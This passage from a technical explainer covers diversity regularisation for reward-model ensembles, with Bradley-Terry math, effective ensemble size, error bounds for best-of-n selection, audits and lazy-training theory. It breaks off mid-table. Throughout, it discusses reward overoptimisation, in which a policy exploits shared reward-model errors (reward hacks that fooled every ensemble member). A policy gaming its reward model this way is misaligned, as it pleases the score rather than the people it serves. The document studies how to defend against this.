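# Diversity regularisation for reward-model ensembles: why different random seeds are not enough

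## Reward models, ensembles and what a random seed changes

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number instead of text. This score should predict how much people would like the response. Developers train reward models on human choices between responses, then use the scores to steer another language model, the policy, towards responses that people prefer. The scores contain mistakes, and a policy optimised strongly enough for high scores drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

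A common defence is a reward-model ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, its members, so that a mistake by one of them counts for less. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, lists ensembles as the predominant method. The easiest way to make members is to run the same training several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it fixes every random choice in the run. Members made this way are often too similar to offset each other's mistakes, since they share nearly everything except the seed. Diversity regularisation is meant to fix that by adding a term to the training objective that rewards differences between members.

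### From preference pairs to scores

Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that a person chose, and the response $y^-$ that the person rejected. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected almost 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels are noisy. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons.

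To turn choices into scores, almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the margin, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset. A pair the model ranks correctly with a margin of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, and a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same margin has a loss of about 3.05.

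Only the margin appears in the loss, and this causes a problem for ensembles. Take any reward model and add a number $C(x)$ to all its scores for prompt $x$. The number cancels in every margin:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + C(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The shifted model predicts the same preferences and has the same loss, so the data cannot determine $C(x)$. This is harmless for a single reward model, because two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

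Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predicted preferences, but it can cause problems when an ensemble combines scores from several models. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both predict the same 73% preference, yet the standard deviation between them is 2.5 on each response, which looks like strong disagreement. The minimum always comes from the lower-scoring member, so an ensemble that uses the minimum relies on that member alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the median and the minimum meaningless under these conditions. The mean still works for choosing among responses to one prompt, because averaging the members' constants shifts every response's score by the same amount.

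Their fix is a small extra penalty in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the term pulls the midpoint of each training pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that people often overlook this step. An older method shifts each model's scores once after training. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. This removes only the model's overall offset, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that offsets which vary from prompt to prompt can survive it. A stricter remedy takes each member's scores for a common set of responses to a prompt and subtracts their average. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, gives this sum-to-zero constraint as a standard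 way to determine the scores uniquely.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and overoptimisation

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means more optimisation, which researchers measure by the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the policy's original distribution. This divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for $n = 64$ and about 8.4 for $n = 12{,}500$. The bound therefore grows much more slowly than the number of samples.

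Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. (A constant $C(x)$ multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which is why it drops out.) A small $\beta$ lets the policy pile its probability onto the highest-scoring responses. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the sort of text that the reward model saw in training.

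Both methods search for high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. A harder search selects more strongly for these errors. In reward overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies with KL penalties of varying strength and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what the labellers preferred.

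Human judgements are expensive, so most experiments replace the human with a "gold" reward model, a much larger one whose scores count as the truth by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the set-up. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and read off the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

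$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). The curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions at $n = 60{,}000$. With reinforcement learning, the curve also rose and fell, but its shape was slightly different.

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly than the score suggests. If the gold score falls as the proxy score rises, the proxy's errors must therefore have more structure than independent normal noise. The KL penalty did not help much in their experiments. It acted like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

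In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design with bigger models (a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters). They found that the best achievable gold score grows slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They also prove an upper bound of this form in a simplified model with independent Gaussian rewards. The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, including training an ensemble of any size on them. However, the simplified model leaves out anything a reward model has learned in pretraining.

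A gold model lets researchers measure the gap between score and "truth" exactly and easily, but that "truth" is another neural network. If the gold model and the proxies share a blind spot, the experiment cannot detect it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences instead and judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data. They worried that its errors might match those of the smaller models, so they added a separate language model as a judge, which revealed more overoptimisation.

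### Combining the members' scores

An ensemble needs a rule that turns several scores into one. The common rules are these:

- The mean of the members' scores.
- The median.
- The minimum, also called the worst case.
- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation or the variance across members.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance for the penalty, while *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard deviation. The choice affects how $\lambda$ is tuned. If every score doubles, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so a $\lambda$ that works for one ensemble may be far too large or too small for another.

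An invented example shows how the rules differ. Five members score a bad response −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4, and all five score a decent rival response −0.2. The bad response has a mean of 0, so it wins under the mean. Its median and minimum are both −1, and its mean minus one standard deviation is 0 − 2 = −2, so the rival wins under all three of those rules. Coste and colleagues make the same point in general terms: one member that overrates a response can dominate the mean, while the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate it. However, the minimum also rejects good responses that a single member underrates.

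If all five members instead score the bad response 4, every rule returns 4 and the penalty for disagreement is zero. No rule for combining scores can remove an error that all the members make, so the differences between members matter more than the choice of rule.

### What a seed controls

Training a reward model has two main stages, each with its own random choices. In pretraining, a network starts from random weights and learns to predict text. In finetuning, developers replace the part that outputs words with a new layer that outputs a single score, then train the model on preference pairs. Members of a pretrain ensemble come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds. Members of a finetune ensemble start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the seed used for preference training.

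Many finetune ensembles use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a $d \times d$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The trainable parameters are often less than 1% of the original model's total. The seed determines $A$'s random initial values, but $B$ starts at zero, so the correction $BA$ is also zero. *AILoRA* (2025), a paper on other ways to initialise LoRA, notes that training therefore begins from the pretrained weights. All the ensemble members begin with the same network beneath the scoring layer, even though their $A$ matrices differ.

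The random $A$ affects the ensemble members once training starts. While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step changes only $B$. That step can change the layer's response only along the $r$ input directions that $A$ picks out. Members with different seeds therefore start from the same point but move in different directions.

| Stage | What the seed sets | What the members still share |
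|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights of the whole network; which sample of the text it sees | Architecture, source of the text, preference pairs |
| Full finetuning | Weights of the new scoring layer; order of the preference pairs; dropout | All pretrained weights, preference pairs and their labels |
| LoRA finetuning | The matrix $A$ in each adapted layer, plus the scoring layer, data order and any dropout | Frozen pretrained weights, $B$ at zero, preference pairs and their labels |

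(Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Eisenstein and colleagues used 5% in their preference-trained reward models.)

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, changing the pretraining seed changed both a model's initial weights and the text it saw. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, and no run completed a full pass through the text collection, so each model saw a different sample of it. They then finetuned each pretrained model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size and let them compare pretrain and finetune ensembles directly. If pretrain ensembles do better, this comparison can't show whether the initial weights or the text made the difference.

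*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes running several seeds and keeping only the reward model with the best validation results, rather than combining the models into an ensemble. Selecting a model this way relies on some seeds producing better models than others, but for an ensemble the seeds must produce models with different faults.

### Different weights, same ranking

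An ensemble needs functional diversity, meaning that its members give different outputs on the same inputs. Different weights don't guarantee this. Doubling every entry of $A$ and halving every entry of $B$ in a LoRA member changes thousands of weights, but the product $BA$ stays the same, and so does every score. A small change to the weights can also have a large effect on the outputs. Flipping the sign of the scoring layer's weights, a few thousand numbers in a model of billions, reverses every ranking.

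Below, four invented ensemble members score four responses to one prompt. Each column sums to zero, which removes the constant $C(x)$.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| b | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| c | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| d | −2.5 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

In a hypothetical ensemble, four reward models all have different weights, but members 1 and 2 still rank the responses identically, as a, b, c, d. Member 3 swaps a and b, and member 4 swaps c and d.

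Prediction disagreement is the share of response pairs on which two members pick different winners. Four responses make six pairs. Members 1 and 2 disagree on none of them. Members 1 and 3 disagree on one, so their disagreement is 1/6. Members 3 and 4 disagree on two, so theirs is 1/3.

Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Spearman's version, for $n$ responses without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

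where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. It is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Members 1 and 2 get 1. Members 1 and 3 get 0.8, because two responses each move by one place: $1 - 12/60$. Members 3 and 4 get 0.6.

Members 1 and 4 have the same disagreement (1/6) and rank correlation (0.8) as members 1 and 3. But in best-of-4 selection, members 1 and 4 both return response a, while member 3 returns b. Both measures have the same value whether two members differ in the order of the top two responses, which changes what the user sees, or the bottom two, which doesn't. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues also report how often two reward models choose the same top response.

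Rankings also omit how strongly each member prefers one response to another. Member 1 scores a above b by 1.0, a 73% preference, and member 2 does so by 0.3, a 57% preference. This difference does not affect best-of-n, but it does affect reinforcement learning, where the margin determines how far the policy shifts its probability from b to a.

All these comparisons must be among responses to the same prompt. If scores from many prompts are pooled, two members' scores can correlate merely because both members give higher scores on the same prompts. Afrin and Shihab cite Landesberg's audit of a single automated judge on 5,000 chatbot prompts, where correlation across prompts badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among four responses to the same prompt.

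Disagreement is also different from error, because two members can agree on the wrong answer. When a pair has a right answer and two members disagree about it, only one of them is wrong.

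## What an ensemble gains when its members err differently

Averaging the scores of several reward models also averages their errors. If member $j$ scores a response at its true quality plus an error $e_j$, the mean score of $J$ members has the error $\bar e = (e_1 + \dots + e_J)/J$, in which errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

### Correlated errors and effective size

Assume that each member's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ across responses, and that the errors of two different members have an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

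$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective size of the ensemble:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of members with uncorrelated errors whose mean would have the same variance. With $\sigma = 1$:

| Members | Variance, $\rho = 0.8$ | Effective size, $\rho = 0.8$ | Variance, $\rho = 0.2$ | Effective size, $\rho = 0.2$ |
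|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 4.17 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of members whose errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.8. With five members, the error variance of the average is 84% of a single member's. Adding fifteen more lowers it only to 81%, and no number of members brings it below 80%. With a correlation of 0.2, two members are enough to lower it to 60%.

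To see where the floor comes from, split each error into a part $c$ that all members have in common and a part $u_j$ that belongs to one member, with all these parts uncorrelated. Then $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u_j)/J$. More members shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The part $c$ is the shared error. (Buying members from different developers does not guarantee a small $c$, since their models' errors correlate too.)

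The table holds $\sigma$ fixed, so it can overstate the benefit of diversity. If a method lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 but raises each member's error variance from 1 to 2.5, the variance of a five-member mean rises from 0.84 to 0.90, and the ensemble is slightly worse than before.

### Spread, and what it costs

A second result covers the same trade-off without any assumption about correlations. In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that for predictions $f_j$ with mean $\bar f$ and a true value $t$,

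$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (f_j - t)^2 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (f_j - \bar f)^2$$

The equation follows from writing $f_j - t$ as $(f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - t)$, squaring it and averaging over members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby called the average squared deviation from the mean the ambiguity, and the equation is now called the ambiguity decomposition. More generally, the spread is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their combined prediction.

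Suppose two members predict 3 and 7 and the truth is 4. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Their spread, the average squared distance from their mean prediction, is 4. The mean prediction's squared error is the difference, 5 − 4 = 1. If the truth is 9 instead, the members' squared errors average 20, the spread is still 4, and the mean prediction's squared error is 16. Because the spread depends only on the predictions, anyone can compute it without labels, but it cannot measure how wrong the ensemble is.

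Reward models train on log loss instead of squared error, but a matching identity holds. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, proved it for a family of losses that includes $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, the Bradley-Terry loss when the chosen response leads by a margin of $m$. If the ensemble averages its members' margins to get $\bar m$, then

$$\ell(\bar m) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \ell(m_j) - \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \big[\ell(m_j) - \ell(\bar m) - \ell'(\bar m)(m_j - \bar m)\big]}_{\text{spread}}$$

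Each bracket is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at $\bar m$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so the spread is never negative, and the loss at the mean margin is never higher than the members' average loss.

If two members have margins of 3 and −1, their losses are 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68. The combined loss, calculated from the mean margin of 1, is 0.31, so the spread is 0.37. If the person had preferred the other response, every margin would change sign. The average member loss would be 1.68 and the combined loss 1.31, so the spread would still be 0.37. It stays the same because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, so reversing the preference adds the mean margin to both the average loss and the combined loss.

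The form of the identity depends on how the ensemble combines its members. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that each loss has its own matching rule for combining members. For log loss, the rule is to average the members' scores before converting them to probabilities. An ensemble that averages the probabilities instead still gains, but the size of the gain depends on the label.

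In either case the combined loss is the mean member loss minus the spread, so added spread helps only if the mean member loss rises by less than the spread does. If a diversity regulariser raises the spread from 0.05 to 0.15 but the mean member loss rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the combined loss gets worse, from 0.55 to 0.60. Wood and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks (20 hidden units each) had much more spread than an ensemble of larger ones (100 units each). The ensemble of larger networks still performed better, because its members were individually much better.

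Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 points from a square wave and withheld different points from each network, hoping that the spread would grow faster than the members' errors. Withholding 40 points from each gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding points sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Penalties that raise disagreement can fail more badly. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that such penalties can lead members to inflate their spread on the training data without any gain on new data.

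The guarantee also fails for rankings. Suppose three members vote on which of two responses is better and split two to one. If the majority is right, the members' average error rate is 1/3 and the vote's is 0. If the majority is wrong, the average is 2/3 and the vote's is 1. The same disagreement helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss only counts right and wrong answers, no way of combining members has a gain that can be computed without the labels. Disagreement between reward models' predictions is therefore weak evidence that combining them improves their choices.

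Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the spread to divide a language model's avoidable loss into two parts. The visible part is the spread, which an ensemble removes. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains, including the members' shared errors. They estimate that a tenfold increase in model size cuts the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48% in Pythia, a family of open models trained with several seeds. These models predict text rather than score responses, but the same split applies to a reward model's log loss.

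### Disagreement misses the shared error

Afrin and Shihab published an analysis in August 2026 that applies this reasoning to reward models under best-of-n selection. They write each member's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is a prompt offset, like $C(x)$ earlier, and $e_j$ is the error that varies between responses. They measure disagreement by the variance of the members' scores for one response. If the members have the same offset and the errors satisfy the assumptions above, its expected value is

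$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

For five members with $\sigma = 1$, the disagreement is 0.16 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.64 at $\rho = 0.2$. The variance of the mean error is 0.84 and 0.36 respectively, so the two quantities sum to 1 in each case. Averaging removes the part of the error that appears as disagreement and leaves the rest in the mean.

The disagreement alone is not enough to work out the remaining error, because that also requires $\sigma$, which the scores do not give. For example, two ensembles of five could both have members whose own errors $u_j$ have a variance of 0.2. If the members of the first also share an error with a variance of 0.8 and those of the second share none, both ensembles have an expected disagreement of 0.16, but the variance of the mean error is 0.84 in the first and 0.04 in the second.

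Afrin and Shihab prove that the error shared by all members cannot be identified from their scores alone. Any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt can be added to the true quality and subtracted from every member's error, which changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. For example, if all five members give long answers an extra point, long answers may really be a point better, or all five members may have the same bias towards length. Only evidence from outside the ensemble, or an added assumption about the form of the errors, can distinguish these two cases. This matters in practice because Eisenstein and colleagues found reward hacks that worked on every member of their ensembles.

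### How much selection can exploit

When an ensemble picks the one of $K$ responses with the highest mean score, that response's error is at most the largest of the $K$ errors. Any bound on the expected largest error therefore also bounds how much the ensemble overstates the chosen response's quality on average.

The bound needs an assumption about extreme errors. Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some number $v$ and every $\lambda$,

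$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda \bar e} \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

Large errors are then no more common than this normal-type limit allows. The number $v$ is at least the variance of $\bar e$, and for normally distributed errors it can equal the variance. The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all $K$ exponentials, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

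The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, so on average the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ plus the mean prompt offset.

For normal errors, five members and $K = 64$, the bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.84 \times 4.16} \approx 2.64$ standard deviations of one member's error at a correlation of 0.8, and about 1.73 at a correlation of 0.2. A single reward model has a bound of 2.88, so the ensemble lowers it by 8% at the higher correlation and 40% at the lower. The bound grows so slowly with $K$ that the less correlated ensemble has a lower bound with 4,096 responses (2.45) than the other has with 64.

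A similar argument bounds the quality lost by picking the response the ensemble scores highest instead of the best of the $K$ responses. This bound is twice as large and does not depend on the prompt offset.

These are upper bounds, and they are often loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated normal errors in 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and $K$, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

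The bound also assumes that the members' scores are on a common scale and that their errors average zero over the responses to each prompt. It does not require the $K$ errors to be independent of each other. If later responses depend on the scores of earlier ones, the bound holds only if the errors remain centred and sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it moves the policy towards responses unlike those used to calibrate the scores.

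The tail assumption matters most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens to best-of-n when quality is bounded and the score adds an independent error:

- With normal errors, the selected response keeps improving as $n$ grows.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are heavier, quality levels off.
- With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen response.

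Errors that depend on quality can make selection worse than random choice. If the errors are normal but vary most among poor responses, the very highest scores come mainly from those responses. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, quality fell at large $n$ even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Measuring the variance of a reward model's errors is therefore not enough to establish the bound. On real responses, however, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and confined to code generation.

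### Measuring shared error from outside

One tempting shortcut is to keep a member back, let the others select, and use the held-out member to judge the winner. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study this idea for repeated scores from one noisy judge. It works if the scores' errors are independent. If they have a correlation of $\rho$ and a normal distribution, the held-out score is expected to retain this share of the error in the mean of the $J$ selecting scores:

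$$\frac{J\rho}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

The same algebra applies to ensemble members with normal errors and equal correlations. If four members select an output and a fifth judges it, the fifth is expected to repeat 50% of the four members' average error at $\rho = 0.2$ and 94% at $\rho = 0.8$. A held-out member is therefore a poor check when errors are highly correlated, which is when the ensemble needs one.

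The outside measure must therefore have different errors from the members. It could be a human rating, a program that checks answers, or a reward model with a different origin, but it will usually be noisy. If the measure gives $q + \eta$, with independent noise $\eta$ of variance $\tau^2$, then subtracting it from each member's score adds the same $-\eta$ to every estimated error. Afrin and Shihab show that this raises the apparent variance of the mean error by $\tau^2$ and leaves disagreement unchanged, as a real shared error would. For example, five members with $\sigma = 1$ and a correlation of 0.2 have an effective size of 2.78. If the measure has a noise variance of 0.5, they appear to have a correlation of 0.47 and an effective size of 1.74.

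Noise in an outside measure inflates the estimated variance of the members' errors. A second measure can correct this. Estimating the errors once with each measure and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates removes the noise's contribution, provided the measures' noises are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625 and a noise variance of 1, one measure gave an estimate of 1.626 and the two together gave 0.623.

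Real reward models are rarely independent. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model as outside measures. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must be a bad measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, but the scores don't show which one.

### The audits of real reward models

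Afrin and Shihab's broadest audit used five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A Llama-based reward model that was in none of the ensembles served as a proxy for true quality. Two small language models, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5, wrote up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. The table compares one DeBERTa model with an ensemble of four (two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral).

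| Measure | SmolLM2, one member | SmolLM2, four members | Qwen2.5, one member | Qwen2.5, four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean error | 1.80 | 1.09 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Effective size | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Overstatement at $K = 32$ | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Quality lost against the best response | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

Four reward models from three families had an effective size of about one and a half independent models. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes between 1.09 and 1.16. These sizes may be too low, because noise in the Llama-based model would look like shared error. The four-model ensemble also reduced overstatement in the scores much more than it reduced the loss of quality, so its choices improved only modestly. This audit tested only one ensemble of four, and the gains could come from which models it added rather than how many.

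A smaller audit with two reward models and 120 prompts gives a rough check of the formulas. Adding the second model lowered the estimated variance only from 0.708 to 0.696. Fitting the equal-variance model gave a correlation of about 0.65 and a predicted disagreement of 0.147, while the measured disagreement was 0.176. At $K = 32$, the largest error among the responses to a prompt averaged 1.02, less than half the bound of 2.20.

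The best-controlled audit tested all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models to address the problem of which models to add. It used GSM8K, where a program can check the answer, so measuring quality did not require another reward model. SmolLM2 wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, 120 of which formed the test set. At $K = 32$, the mean of all five members selected a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single member (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overstatement fell by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1.

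On the same problems, no other rule reliably selected more correct answers than the plain mean. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both reached 10.8%, which differs from the mean by one problem in 120. About 37% of the test problems had a correct answer available, so the ensembles missed most of these under every rule. However, only 3% of SmolLM2's answers are correct, and the comparison could change with a stronger policy.

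Afrin and Shihab also tried using disagreement to choose which prompts to train a policy on. Over three paired seeds, training on high-disagreement prompts beat training on random ones by 0.023 on a held-out judge's score. The 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so three seeds are too few to tell whether the method helps.

Finally, they tried to replace the assumed $v$ with a guaranteed upper limit, estimated from 80 pairs of responses using the GSM8K answer checker and the Llama-based reward model. The estimated error variance was small (a median of 0.017), but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so none of the 855 bounds they computed was tighter than the one already guaranteed by the range of the scores. They estimated that a useful bound would need around 100,000 pairs.

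## Lazy-training theory: how a shared starting point fixes the outcome

The correlation between two reward models' errors depends on how training changes the small differences their seeds create at the start. Nobody can calculate this exactly for large networks in general. In lazy training, however, the weights move so little that the model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point, and an exact formula gives the trained model's output on every input. The seed affects only two parts of this formula, and ensemble members finetuned from one pretrained model can be nearly alike in both.

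### From small steps to a formula

Let $x$ stand for a prompt with two responses, and $f(x;\theta)$ for the margin between them under a reward model with weights $\theta$. (Working with margins removes the constant $C(x)$.) Training starts at the weights $\theta_0$, where the margin is $f_0(x)$. Near the start,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient lists how much the margin changes for a small change in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can depend on the text in a complicated way. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) bounds the error of this approximation by a multiple of the squared distance from the weights' starting point, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

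Suppose training minimises the squared loss $\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the target margin for training pair $i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$. Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the margin on any pair $x$, including pairs outside the training data:

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

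The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (unrelated to the number of responses $K$ in best-of-n). It is large when changing the same weights moves both margins in the same direction, so correcting one margin also moves the other. When it is zero, training on one pair does not change the other pair's margin.

In lazy training the gradients hardly change, so $K$ stays fixed. Write $X$ for all the training pairs together and $K(X,X)$ for the matrix of kernel values between them. With very small steps, the errors $u = f(X) - y$ follow $du/dt = -K(X,X)\,u$, and they shrink to zero if the matrix is invertible. Adding up all the changes gives the trained function:

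$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

The last bracket contains the corrections that training has to make. The inverse matrix turns them into one coefficient per training pair, and $K(x,X)$ combines these coefficients into the correction for the new pair $x$.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, rearrange the formula into two parts:

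$$f(x) = \underbrace{K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y}_{\text{learned from the labels}} + \underbrace{f_0(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{left over from the start}}$$

Both $f_0$ and $K$ come from the initial weights, and nothing else in the formula depends on the seed. If two members have the same kernel, the first part is the same for both and cancels when one subtracts their margins. Their disagreement then contains no information about the labels. It would be the same if the labels were clean, noisy or random. (He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member to restore variation that the leftover part lacks.)

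### A linear example

As an example, suppose a reward model has three weights $w$ and scores a response with features $\varphi$ at $w\cdot\varphi$. The gradient of a margin is the difference between the two responses' features, which doesn't depend on $w$, so the linear approximation is exact. The training data are a single preference with feature difference (1, 1, 0) and a target margin of 2.

Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 1, 0). A member that starts from zero weights therefore ends at (1, 1, 0), where the margin is 2. A second member starts from (0.1, −0.1, 0.2), where the margin on the training pair is also 0, so it moves by the same amount and ends at (1.1, 0.9, 0.2).

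| Feature difference | Margins at the start | Margins after training | Disagreement |
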